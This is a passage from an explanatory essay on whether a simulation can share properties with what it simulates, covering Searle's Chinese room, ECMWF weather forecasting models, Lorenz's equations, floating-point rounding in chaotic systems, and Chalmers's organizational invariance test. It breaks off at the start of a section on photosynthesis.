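# Simulation and replication: whether a simulated physical process can have the properties of the original

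## What it means to model, simulate or replicate a process

A computer simulation is a calculation that follows, step by step, how another process changes. Meteorologists simulate storms, and however accurate the calculation is, nothing near the computer gets wet. Neuroscientists simulate networks of nerve cells, and in principle someone could simulate a whole human brain in the same way. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such a simulation would feel anything. Some argue that it would feel nothing, just as a simulated storm wets nothing. Others reply that experience, unlike wetness, may depend on how a system works rather than what it is made of, in which case an accurate enough simulation might have it too.

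### Terms, with a diamond as the example

In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland compared two kinds of artificial diamond. Jewellers use the name "simulated diamond" for glass or another cheap material that looks like diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a factory or laboratory but, as Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), has the physical and chemical properties of a real diamond because it is one. Haugeland was interested in intelligence, which might likewise be fake, or real but from an unusual source. The jeweller's use of "simulated" differs from the computing sense, because the stone only imitates the look of a diamond and involves no calculation.

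A model is a description or object that represents some features of a thing and leaves out the rest. A model of a diamond can be a frame of balls and sticks or a set of equations for the forces between carbon atoms. A simulation is a process, usually run on a computer, that tracks how another process changes and whose states people interpret as representing the states of that process. A program simulates diamond growth when it uses the equations to calculate, in small time steps, where each atom moves as a crystal grows under pressure. When the program finishes, the computer's memory holds a list of atomic positions, which can't cut glass as a diamond can. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, stress that a climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its variables as pressure, temperature and velocity.

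Replication means building a second system in which the same kind of physical causal process occurs. A press that squeezes carbon into diamond replicates what happens deep in the earth. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle calls this duplication.

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system carries out. On Kanai and Ma's definition, the machine's physical states must correspond to the states of the computation and must follow one another as the computation requires, over the whole range of inputs and not just on one run. A film of the growing crystal fails this test. It shows the right frames in the right order, but it would show the same frames whatever starting temperature the chemist had chosen. A computer running the diamond program passes, because a different temperature leads to different later states. (Kanai and Ma add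 a stricter relation, intrinsic realization, for cases where those states are real, causally effective divisions of the machine and not groupings that an observer picked.)

A computer can implement a computation in full but only simulate a crystal. This distinction matters to much of the dispute about brains, because implementing a computation is enough to produce experience if experience belongs to the computation. If it belongs to the physical process instead, a machine would have to replicate that process.

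Causal organization is the pattern of which parts of a system affect which others, and how, regardless of what the parts are made of. In a diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four neighbours, and a push on one spreads to the rest. Steel balls joined by springs could have roughly the same pattern. They would pass vibrations along somewhat as the crystal does, but would not burn to carbon dioxide. Some properties therefore depend on the organization, while others depend on the substrate, which is the physical material and processes in which the organization exists.

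Experiential properties, also called phenomenal properties or qualia, are what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as how red looks or how pain feels. A diamond presumably has none, but a person looking at its glitter does. Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, uses "consciousness" for the states of sentience or awareness that begin when we wake from dreamless sleep and last until we lose them again, and he counts dreams among them. He sees no separate problem of qualia, because he thinks no consciousness would remain without them. His definition picks out consciousness but leaves open what it consists in, much as "the clear liquid in rivers and lakes" picks out water without specifying that it is H₂O. It therefore also leaves open whether a computer could be conscious.

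### Searle's argument

Searle's 1980 paper is the usual source of the storm comparison. It argues against what he named strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for testing ideas about the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that, on the weak view, simulation is useful for studying the mind just as it is for studying the weather.

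Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program stored a general description of what happens in restaurants, so it could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story leaves that out.

Searle then imagines himself doing the program's work. He is locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, which he does not know, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in more symbols, and he passes back the ones the rules prescribe. He does not know that they call one batch a story, another batch questions, and his replies answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running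 the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

An obvious reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and scratch paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. The weakness in this answer is that a part of him, such as this system, can have a property that he lacks. A man who mechanically follows millions of rules need not have any insight into the process he is carrying out. Searle's better point is that the only reason his critics have offered for believing in the extra understanding is that the answers are right, and whether right answers suffice is what is in dispute. The thought experiment shows that the man gains no understanding,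 but it doesn't settle whether anything else in the room does.

Searle attributes the reply that matters most for brain simulation to Berkeley and M.I.T. It concerns a program that contains no facts about restaurants and instead simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) of a Chinese speaker reading the story. If we deny that this machine understands, the argument goes, we must also deny that the speaker does, because the two would not differ at the level of the synapses.

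Searle remarks that simulating the brain is an odd thing for a partisan of strong AI to propose, since the whole idea had been that one could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the symbols in the Chinese room with water pipes. The man looks up in his English rulebook which valves to open and close. Each water connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and when he has turned all the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd to say that they understand it together. For anyone tempted by that view, he adds that the man could work the pipes in his imagination. He argues that the simulator copies the formal structure of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal properties, above all its ability to produce mental states.

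The verdict on the pipes is an intuition that someone who thinks computation suffices will not share. Kanai and Ma hold that if a bizarre system really did have the organization on which consciousness depends, its strangeness would no longer be an argument against its being conscious. The pipes may also lack the brain's causal organization as well as its chemistry, because one neuron acts on the next in a brain, while at least part of that influence in Searle's plumbing runs through a man consulting a book. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the same verdict applies to a machine whose parts affect one another directly, as neurons do.

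Near the end of the paper, Searle asks why anyone believed in strong AI. He points out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to drench us, or a simulation of lactation to produce milk. He argues that expecting understanding from a simulation of understanding confuses simulation with duplication, which is "the same mistake, whether it is pain, love, cognition, fires, or rainstorms."

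The comparison is effective against the view that simulating a process always yields its products, but it does not show that simulation never does. Rapaport points out that a computer running an arithmetic algorithm really does arithmetic, and he expects the same of any aspect of cognition that turns out to be computable. Searle anticipated a version of this argument, that brains and computers both process information while storms do not. He replied that if "processing information" implies understanding, the computer does not do it, because it only shuffles symbols. If the phrase does not imply understanding, he argued, then stomachs and rainstorms process information too, and the likeness between brain and computer does not support the argument.

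The storm argument still needs the premise that experience is more like rain than like a sum. Kanai and Ma make the same objection more strictly, arguing that "it is a simulation" does not entail "it is not conscious", and that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must say which relevant structure is missing. Searle's candidate is the brain's causal powers, but he does not say which features of the brain supply them. His 1980 argument is also mainly about understanding and what he calls intentionality, the way beliefs and desires are about things, and it covers pain only by extension. In 1998 he makes the claim for consciousness directly, writing that brains cause it in a way that livers, television sets and commercial computers do not. He presents this as something we already know, but a defender of computation would dispute the claim about computers.

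Searle holds that human beings are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, because whoever duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects. He allows that Martians might have minds with brains made of different stuff, and treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. When critics object that engineers may one day build devices with whatever causal processes the mind requires, he agrees, and replies only that this abandons the original thesis about programs. In Haugeland's terms, he accepts that an artificial mind could be like a synthetic diamond, which is manufactured but still a real diamond.

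For Searle, "duplication" requires a system to match the original's causal powers, and its material matters only so far as those powers depend on it. Kanai and Ma use the word more strictly, for systems that also reproduce the original's physical constitution.

### Three things people call simulating a mind

The phrase can mean imitating behaviour, reproducing mental functions or calculating the biophysics of neurons, and an argument about one of these may not apply to the others.

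Imitating behaviour means producing the outputs a person would produce. Rapaport traces this aim to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name and set the goal of a machine that behaves in ways people would call intelligent in a human. This kind of imitation most resembles the jeweller's glass stone, because matching the outputs does not determine what process produces them.

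Reproducing functions means carrying out the same kinds of steps that lead a person from input to output, such as storing, comparing and inferring. The Logic Theorist, a program exhibited in 1956, proved theorems in propositional logic, and its makers based it on observations of how people prove them. In *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) wrote that AI researchers think it is not essential whether electronics, neurochemistry or a person shuffling paper by rule carries out the steps. He was writing about intelligence and made no claim there about experience.

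A simulation of neural biophysics works at a much lower level. The program stores numbers that represent the voltages across cell membranes, the strengths of synapses and the concentrations of neurotransmitters, and calculates how they change. This may produce behaviour if the calculation is good enough and has suitable inputs, but the programmer need not know what any of the activity is for. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whom Rapaport quotes, worried in 1990 that someone might reproduce a person's neural circuitry in a computer without any insight into why the result seemed to think. The brain simulator reply is about this kind of simulation. A program can also combine the two approaches. McCarthy suggested that if hormones influence human decisions in a continuous, chemical way, programmers could add a digital simulation of the hormones to a program that reasons.

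A language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, is an artificial neural network. Developers train it on text, adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts the text well. The network's units are loosely named after neurons, but the model does not simulate neurons or track membrane voltages and neurotransmitters. It imitates linguistic behaviour and may reproduce some of the functions behind it. Even if an accurate brain simulation would have experience, it would not follow that a language model has any.

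### Three answers

Computational functionalists hold that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the machine is made of. Kanai and Ma defend a conditional version of this view, arguing that if experience depends on computational organization that a system has in its own right, then any system with the same organization shares the experience, even if people call it a simulation.

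Searle and others hold that computation alone cannot produce experience. According to biological naturalism, biological processes in the brain or body produce experience, and calculating those processes does not make a computer undergo them. A manufactured brain might still have experience if it replicated the processes that produce it.

On another view, whether a simulation has the properties of the original depends on the physical causal structure of the machine running it. The main example is integrated information theory, which identifies experience with a physical system's irreducible cause-effect structure. On this theory, two machines could run the same brain simulation and differ in experience because their circuits differ. Hardware whose parts affect one another as neurons do might replicate the brain's experience even if an ordinary computer does not.

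## What a weather simulation reproduces and what it leaves out

### From observations to a forecast

Searle used rainstorms as an example of something a computer can simulate without producing. Weather services run such simulations every day. One of the leading global models is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF brought the current version, Cycle 50r1, into service on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

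A forecast begins with measurements from satellites, weather balloons, ground stations and ocean floats. As Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025) explain in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, the software collects the measurements from a 12-hour window, sorts them into 15-minute slots and assigns the same time to every measurement in a slot. Satellites measure radiation, not temperature or humidity, so the software also calculates the radiation the simulated atmosphere would emit and compares it with the satellite measurements.

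The measurements leave most of the atmosphere uncovered, so they aren't enough to start a forecast. The computer takes a short forecast from the previous cycle, runs it over the period the measurements cover, and adjusts the starting state until the run matches both the earlier forecast and the new measurements as closely as possible. This process, called data assimilation, produces a value for every point on a three-dimensional grid, including points over the ocean where nobody took measurements.

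ECMWF's grid points are about 9 km apart horizontally and stacked in 137 levels, up to a height of roughly 80 km. The grid has 6,599,680 columns, according to *IFS*, a data guide from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), so there are about 900 million points in total. For each point, the computer stores the wind, temperature and humidity, and the amounts of cloud water, ice, rain and snow.

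The calculation treats the atmosphere as a compressible fluid that obeys Newton's laws of motion and the laws of heat. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives the equations in full. The one for the eastward wind, u, has roughly this form:

∂u/∂t = A + f·v + G + P + K

The left side is how fast the eastward wind changes at a fixed place. A is the change from air moving in with a different wind speed. f·v is the Coriolis effect, the sideways deflection of moving air on a rotating planet. Here v is the northward wind, and f is twice the Earth's rotation rate times the sine of the latitude. G is the push from differences in pressure, P is the estimated effect of processes too small for the grid, and K is a small amount of smoothing. Similar equations govern the northward wind, temperature, moisture and mass.

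The computer advances the equations in steps of several minutes. ECMWF's *Semi-Lagrangian semi-implicit technique in IFS* (2024) describes the method for moving air. The method treats each grid point as the place where a small parcel of air arrives at the end of the step, and calculates where that parcel started. The program takes the wind, temperature and moisture there and adds the effects of the forces. After enough steps, the stored values represent the atmosphere tomorrow or in 15 days. The output is a file of numbers (for example, 12 mm of rain in six hours at a point near Bergen) that other software draws as a map.

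The processor holds each number as a pattern of high and low voltages. When it adds two wind speeds, transistors switch, charge flows onto some wires and off others, and a new pattern settles in a register, one of the processor's small stores. The voltages vary continuously, and Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, points out that forcing them into just two categories takes a lot of engineering. The circuit that adds wind speeds would add bank balances in the same way. As Searle said, nothing gets wet. The machine does give off heat, but the amount depends on how hard the processors work, so a simulated heatwave warms the room no more than a simulated blizzard.

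The simulation shares some of the atmosphere's causal organization. If someone lowers the pressure at one place in the starting state, the calculated winds around it change, and so do the moisture they carry and the rain downwind, roughly as they would in real air. But the influence takes a different route inside the computer. At every step, the IFS converts the wind, temperature and surface pressure from grid values into a sum of waves that span the globe, and then converts them back, because parts of the calculation are faster in that form. The size of each wave depends on values from all over the planet, whereas air in the atmosphere pushes only on the air next to it.

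### Below the grid

A thundercloud may be only a few kilometres wide, so a 9 km grid is too coarse to represent one. The shortest wave that the IFS represents spans four grid points, or about 36 km. The combined effect of smaller processes is estimated from the values on the grid, using formulas called parametrizations. ECMWF uses them for processes including convection, clouds, turbulence, radiation, the drag of small hills, and the exchange of heat and water with the ground.

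Deep convection, the rise of warm, moist air that builds thunderclouds, shows how a parametrization works. The program calculates how much energy a rising parcel of air could gain in each column of the grid. It then works out how strong the convection would have to be to use up that energy in a given time, and changes the column's temperature, moisture and wind to match. The program represents only the estimated effect of thunderclouds on the column, not the clouds themselves.

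This can put simulated rain in the wrong place. The parametrizations work on one vertical column at a time, and earlier versions of the IFS left out the causal link from wind to falling rain, so showers tended to stay where they formed when they should have drifted inland from the coast. Polichtchouk and colleagues report that in Cycle 50r1 much of this rain is handled in another part of the program, where the wind can carry it and some of it can evaporate. Rainfall forecasts over Europe and the USA then agreed better with radar.

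Other approximations save computing time. ECMWF runs the full radiation calculation only once an hour, on a coarser grid of about 55 km, and interpolates the results to the model's finer grid. The IFS also uses the hydrostatic approximation, which sets the pressure at each height equal to the weight of the air above. This is accurate for weather systems hundreds of kilometres wide, but not for the updraught in a thunderstorm, where the air accelerates upwards.

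A finer grid reduces what the formulas have to cover. ECMWF has run research simulations with a grid spacing of 0.7 km, which is fine enough to represent a large thundercloud. But raindrops and the smallest eddies are millimetres across, so even that grid is hundreds of thousands of times too coarse for them.

### One step of Lorenz's equations

Nobody could work through a step of the IFS by hand, but a much smaller model of convection has only three variables. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, published it in 1963. It describes a layer of fluid that is warm at the bottom and cool at the top, so that fluid rises in some places and sinks in others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lorenz equations* derives the model from the full equations for such a layer, by writing the flow as a series of ever finer patterns and discarding all but the first few terms. The variable x stands for the strength of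 the circulation, y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z for how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. The equations are:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz

Here σ is the ratio of how readily the fluid spreads momentum to how readily it spreads heat, ρ measures the strength of the heating, and β depends on the width of the circulating rolls. The usual values are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3.

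If x, y and z all start at 1, x changes at a rate of 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, y at 1 × (28 − 1) − 1 = 26, and z at 1 × 1 − 8/3 × 1 ≈ −1.67. With a time step of 0.01, each new value is the old value plus 0.01 times its rate, so the new state is about (1, 1.26, 0.983). If these numbers describe a fluid, the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid has grown by about a quarter, while the circulation is as strong as before. In the next step, the larger temperature difference begins to drive the circulation, and x rises to 1.026.

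Calculating convection by hand puts new figures on a sheet of paper, and calculating it by computer changes some voltages. No fluid warms, rises or sinks in either case. The only part of convection present is the pattern of dependence, in which a change in the variable y leads to a later change in x.

The step is also slightly inaccurate, because it treats the rates as constant for the whole 0.01 units of time. Recalculating them several times within the step gives a more accurate result of about (1.013, 1.260, 0.985). However, even a perfect solution to Lorenz's equations could fail to match the behavior of a real layer of fluid. According to lecture notes from Caltech, the equations do not accurately describe convection when the heating is strong enough to make the system chaotic, as it is at ρ = 28.

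Chaos here means that small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate. Highfield recounts that Lorenz came across this in 1961 when he reran part of a weather simulation with rounded numbers from a printout and got entirely different weather. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) showed that non-repeating solutions in systems of this type are ordinarily unstable in this way. In the three-variable model, two starting states that differ by a millionth typically lead to unrelated states after about 2,000 time steps of 0.01.

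### Rounding errors in a chaotic system

A computer has to round most numbers, so its arithmetic keeps introducing small differences. An even simpler chaotic system, x → 2x mod 1, shows how badly rounding can distort a result. Each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. In exact arithmetic, starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, then repeats those four numbers for ever.

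A computer using double precision, the standard format with about 16 significant digits, is still within a hundred-thousandth of this sequence after 40 steps. After 50 steps it gives 0.40625 instead of 0.4, after 54 it gives 0.5, and from step 55 onward it gives exactly 0.

The cause is a single rounding at the start. One tenth has endless digits in binary, as one third does in decimal, so the computer stores the nearest number it can, which is 3,602,879,701,896,397 divided by 2 to the power 55. Every doubling after that is exact, but each one shifts the binary digits one place to the left and drops any digit that passes the point, so no digits remain after 55 doublings. A program that stored 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 would avoid the problem. But this works only for starting values that are fractions, and almost all numbers between 0 and 1 are irrational, with digits that neither end nor repeat.

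Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied the same rule with other multipliers in place of 2 to find out whether averages stay accurate even when individual sequences do not. Single precision, a format with about seven significant digits, has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so they could work out where each one ends up. From this they calculated the averages that infinitely many runs of infinite length would produce and compared them with the exact mathematical values.

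For every even multiplier, all the sequences end at 0, so the long-run average of x is 0 when it should be 1/2. Odd multipliers give only small errors, but these are still about a hundred times larger than rounding alone would explain. Multipliers that are not whole numbers give plausible but wrong results. Across the averages of x, x² and so on up to x¹⁰⁰, the largest error was about 2.5% for a multiplier of 5/4, 7.5% for 3/2 and 14% for 4/3.

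Boghosian and colleagues trace these errors to the repeating cycles that a chaotic system contains. With a multiplier of 3/2, the exact rule has cycles of every length from three steps upwards. The single-precision version has only ten cycles, the longest of which is 11,050 steps, and every run eventually falls into one of them. They argue that more digits would not fix this, since any finite format leaves out most of the cycles. Boghosian told Tufts Now (2019) that a quantum computer would not help either if it still stored numbers in floating-point format, which both single and double precision use.

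Weather forecasts can have the right statistics even though forecasters don't expect any single run to match the real weather for long. ECMWF makes 50 runs from slightly different starting states, plus one from its best estimate, and uses the spread to judge probabilities. If it rains in Paris in 17 of the 51 runs, the forecast chance of rain is about one in three. For this to work, the runs need to have the right statistics as a group, but each run doesn't need to be right.

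The doubling rule shows how simulated values can have the right distribution even when the individual values are wrong. Suppose the program added a random binary digit to the end of the number after every doubling. Its values would no longer follow the true sequence from 0.1, but they would spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they do in almost every true sequence. Rounding in a weather model may have a similar effect, because most of the model's operations round their results, which keeps changing the last digits. A weather model's state also consists of billions of numbers rather than one, so the model would probably take far longer than 15 days of simulated weather to fall into a repeating cycle. Boghosian and colleagues found that errors were smaller where the longest cycle was longer, which fits this explanation. But they expect complex systems to have worse problems than their simple one,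 although they did not test a weather model.

Defenders of computer simulations often appeal to the shadowing lemma, which guarantees that, in certain chaotic systems, a computed sequence with small enough errors at each step stays close to some true sequence. Boghosian and colleagues reply that the true sequence may be very unusual. When the doubling rule runs down to 0, the computer exactly follows the true sequence that starts from the rounded value of 0.1, but that sequence gives no information about typical behaviour.

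The better evidence for forecasts comes from comparing them with the weather. Polichtchouk and colleagues report that more of ECMWF's system now runs in single precision, with no loss of quality in its estimates of forecast error. That can't rule out a fault common to single and double precision, but checks against radar and weather stations can reveal one if it is large enough to matter. Someone who calculates averages for a turbulent flow that nobody has measured has no such check. (Highfield, who has written with Coveney, uses the result to question whether a digital machine could reproduce a mind, which depends on whether minds need the detail that rounding destroys.)

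### Forecasting without the equations of motion

ECMWF also runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which forecasts weather without solving the equations of motion. ECMWF introduced it experimentally in 2023 (ECMWF, 2025). Like language models, AIFS is a neural network. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and estimates the state six hours from now. It then uses that estimate as input for the next six hours, and so on. The developers trained it on records of past weather and did not write in a Coriolis term or a rule that air flows from high pressure towards low.

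ECMWF reports that the second version, which went live on the same day as Cycle 50r1, predicts ocean waves several days ahead substantially better than the IFS does, and that its forecasts of snow cover are closer to observations. A model can therefore predict outcomes as well as the equations do, or better, without calculating the process that produces them. The network does not calculate how a shower grows and dies between two of its six-hour steps, though its rainfall forecasts can still include the rain the shower produces.

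The network still depends indirectly on the equations. Developers trained it on gridded records that ECMWF had produced by data assimilation, using the IFS to fill in what nobody measured, and ECMWF fine-tuned the first version on the IFS's operational analyses. The network may also have learned relationships that resemble parts of the physics, since wind and pressure are closely linked in its training data. Accurate forecasts alone can't establish this. A useful test would be to change the input pressure to a pattern unlike any weather on record and see whether the output winds respond as real air would.

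### A rotating tank of water

Physicists can also study the atmosphere without calculating the flow, by using a round tank of water on a turntable. They cool the water in the middle, which represents the pole, and warm it at the rim, which represents the tropics. Warm water rises at the rim, cold water sinks in the middle, and the rotation deflects the flow between them. When the tank turns slowly, the circulation looks the same all the way round, but when it turns faster, the flow breaks up into waves and eddies like those that bring changeable weather to Europe and North America. In both the tank and the atmosphere, the eddies draw their energy from the temperature difference, as warm fluid rises and cold fluid sinks beside it.

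A tank a few tens of centimetres wide can behave like an atmosphere thousands of kilometres across because the flow depends on the ratios between different effects, not on size as such. One such ratio is the Rossby number, which compares the fluid's own acceleration with the Coriolis effect. Fluid that moves at speed U and changes its motion over a distance L has an acceleration of about U²/L. The Coriolis acceleration is about fU. Dividing the first by the second gives

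Ro = U/(fL)

For a weather system in the middle latitudes, U is about 10 metres per second, L about 1,000 km, and f about 0.0001 per second, so Ro = 10/(0.0001 × 1,000,000) = 0.1. A tank that turns once every 12.6 seconds has an f of 1 per second. If the water in it moves at 1 cm per second in eddies 10 cm across, Ro is again 0.01/(1 × 0.1) = 0.1. Rotation dominates to the same degree in both systems, and the fluid tends to flow around regions of high and low pressure instead of straight from one to the other. The fluid crosses an eddy in 10 seconds in the tank and in a little over a day in the atmosphere.

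The tank replicates the large-scale motion of a heated, rotating fluid, but its flow is not dynamically similar to the atmosphere's. Dynamic similarity requires all the ratios that matter to the two flows to be the same, not just the Rossby number. The Reynolds number compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity, and with these figures it is about 1,000 in the tank but several hundred billion in the atmosphere, so the tank lacks the atmosphere's fine turbulence. The tank's base is also flat, whereas the Earth's surface is curved. The water forms no clouds or rain, so it can't reproduce the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses.

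The tank also can't forecast the weather, because an experimenter can't set the water to match this morning's weather over France and read off tomorrow's. Of the three systems, the tank is physically the most like the atmosphere but the least useful for predicting a particular day's weather. The learned model can predict some things better than the IFS, even though it has none of the air's motion and doesn't solve the equations for it.

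| Method | Shared outcome | Shared causal organization | Shared physical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical model (IFS) | Wind, temperature and rain on particular days, until chaos makes them unpredictable; beyond that, probabilities | Much of it on scales above about 36 km, such as pressure changing wind and wind carrying moisture; estimates replace smaller processes | None of the airflow or rain; transistors switch |
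| Learned model (AIFS) | The same kinds of forecast, more accurate for some quantities | Uncertain; the output depends on the input in ways learned from past weather, in six-hour jumps | None of the airflow or rain; transistors switch |
| Heated rotating tank | Types of flow, such as waves and eddies, but no particular day's weather | The links between heating, rotation and large-scale flow; none that involve clouds or rain | Real convection and rotation, in water instead of air |

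## Which properties a simulation shares with its original

### Chalmers's test

A simulation of weather produces no wind, but a simulation of a pocket calculator really does add. David Chalmers (2012) gives a test for telling such cases apart in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that leaves a system's causal organization intact. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a small part with another that responds to the same inputs in the same way, or swapping the mechanical links in a telephone exchange for electrical ones. A property that survives all such changes can't depend on what the parts are made of, so any simulation with the same causal organization has it too.

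Chalmers says that such a simulation replicates the property instead of merely simulating it. He means only that the simulation really has the property. The rotating tank contains real convection, the same kind of physical process as in its original, but the computer does not need to contain the same kind of process as what it simulates.

The test covers only simulations that share the original's causal organization. A program can predict what a system will do without sharing that organization, and ECMWF's learned weather model may be an example. A computer can also happen to have a property that fails the test. For example, a computer that simulates a two-kilogram brick may itself weigh two kilograms, but not because of the simulation.

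### From adding to being wet

A simulation of an adding machine also adds. In a mechanical cash register, a wheel that shows 7 and advances by 5 goes past 9, stops at 2 and pushes the next wheel on by one, so the register shows 12. Electronic counters that carry in the same way also give 12, and so does a computer that simulates the register wheel by wheel. A shopkeeper could use any of the three to work out a bill.

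In Hofstadter's (1981) invented dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, Pat, a biology student, doubts that a cash register really calculates when its gears mesh. Sandy, a philosophy student, agrees that the register doesn't feel what a child feels when doing arithmetic, but denies that the feeling is part of calculating. If it were, a program would have to get careless and doodle in the margin before it could really do a sum. Adding is an organizational invariant only if Sandy is right to separate the operation from what it is like to perform it.

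A simulation of a sorting process also sorts if the items are data. If a program puts the numbers 3, 1, 2 in order, a simulation of that program also produces 1, 2, 3. But simulating a machine that sorts eggs by weight leaves the real eggs where they were. The simulation can produce a correctly ordered list of the eggs, but someone or something still has to move them.

Playing chess also carries over to a simulation, for a similar reason. The rules define which positions can follow which, and players can use wooden pieces, a screen or postcards. A simulated chess computer, connected to an opponent, chooses real moves and can win a real game. But only the playing carries over. Sandy points out that the chess programs of 1981 felt no disappointment about losing, because they just compared many numbers and picked the largest.

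Keeping time is a harder case. A computer can simulate an hour of a pendulum clock's movement in a second, with every gear affecting the next as it should. The simulation shares the clock's causal organization but is useless for catching a train, because organization as Chalmers describes it doesn't fix how long each step takes. Keeping time therefore fails the test. A programmer can still make the simulated clock keep time by tying each simulated second to a fixed number of vibrations of the computer's quartz crystal, but then a real physical rhythm does the work. Alexander Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that a clock is only metal in motion until someone takes a position of its hands to mean 3 p.m. He is right about the meaning, but the clock's regular rate doesn't depend on anyone reading it. (Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes on to argue that all computation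 depends on an interpreter in this way.)

Preserving how a system's parts affect one another is not enough to preserve flying, which also depends on where the system is. Chalmers observes that someone could move an airplane to the ground without changing these interactions, and it would no longer be flying. Digestion is not preserved either, because it also depends on chemistry. If someone gradually replaced the parts of the gut with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, food would at some point stop breaking down and yielding energy.

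A simulation does not share wetness with its original either. A towel is wet when liquid clings to its fibres, and water clings because of the forces between its molecules and theirs. A computer could calculate those forces for every molecule and correctly predict how far a drop would spread, but a towel laid on the computer would stay dry. As Kanai and Ma point out, simulated water might still dissolve simulated salt and make a simulated body float. It would then have some of water's causal roles within the simulation, but it would not wet anything outside.

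Defining causal organization more finely, so that it included every atom, would not make digestion a property that a simulation can share with its original. Digestion has to happen to actual food, and a simulation that tracked every atom of a meal would still leave the meal itself undigested.

Chalmers accepts that most properties, like flying and digesting, do not carry over to a simulation, and neither do some mental ones. Someone who knows that it is raining would no longer know it if the rain stopped, even if nothing in their brain had changed, so knowledge depends partly on the outside world. He argues that properties such as learning and perceiving otherwise carry over, because they are defined by what causes them and what they cause. Experience needs a separate argument, since how pain feels does not seem to be just a matter of what pain causes. For this he uses a thought experiment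 in which silicon chips gradually replace a brain's neurons. The test alone can't settle whether a brain simulation would feel anything, but it shows that the two sides disagree about whether experience is an organizational invariant.

### The storm analogy as an argument

In the June 2026 blog post *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, Reichert distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a simulated mind is no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. It may mean that a simulation of consciousness isn't consciousness. This is true by definition if "simulation" means a fake, but nobody believes that fake consciousness is real. Or it may mean that a simulated brain isn't a brain, and therefore isn't conscious. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since a simulated calculator isn't made of plastic and wires and still calculates.

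The conclusion still needs the premise that experience, like wetness, depends on material. Chalmers denies this premise, and the storm example doesn't support it. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities objects that choosing rain as the example already assumes that material matters, because anything that isn't made of water isn't rain. The blog's counterexample is a letter written on a computer and sent by email, which is a real letter even if nobody prints it, because the words matter more than the paper.

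The examples of the calculator and the letter can't settle the matter in favour of computation either. They show that a simulation shares the properties that depend only on organization, but to conclude that it shares experience, one must already assume that experience is one of those properties. Someone who thinks experience is a physical product of the brain, like heat, has no reason to grant this.

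We can't judge whether experience is likely to fail Chalmers's test by counting how many other properties fail it, because there is no sensible way to count properties. Some things a brain does fail the test and others pass. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, makes the hormone oxytocin, but a simulated hypothalamus would make none. Other parts of the brain store a telephone number and recall it a minute later, and a simulation with the right organization could do the same. We therefore can't infer from the fact that experience comes from the brain whether it is more like making a hormone or more like recalling a number.

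The word "simulation" may itself be a distraction. Reichert compares a weight on a spring with a pendulum. If x is how far the spring has stretched and θ is the angle of the pendulum, then for small swings

acceleration of x = −(k/m)·x and acceleration of θ = −(g/L)·θ

where k is the stiffness of the spring, m the mass of the weight, g the strength of gravity and L the length of the pendulum. For a 1 kg weight on a spring with a stiffness of 9.8 newtons per metre, k/m is 9.8. For a pendulum 1 metre long, g/L is also 9.8. A computer can therefore do exactly the same calculation for both, and each will swing back and forth about once every two seconds. If the computer's memory holds the value 0.1, this can mean that the spring has stretched by 10 cm or that the pendulum is nearly 6 degrees from vertical. Nothing in the machine settles which of the two it is simulating, because that depends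 on what people are using it for.

Whether a machine feels pain presumably doesn't depend on what people use it for. Reichert concludes that computational functionalists need only claim that the brain and the computer carry out the same relevant computation, and that they can make this claim without using the word "simulation".

### Photosynthesis and the artificial heart

Lerchner offers two biological cases that are closer to the brain than rain is. One is photosynthesis, in which a plant uses sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into glucose and oxygen:

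6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂

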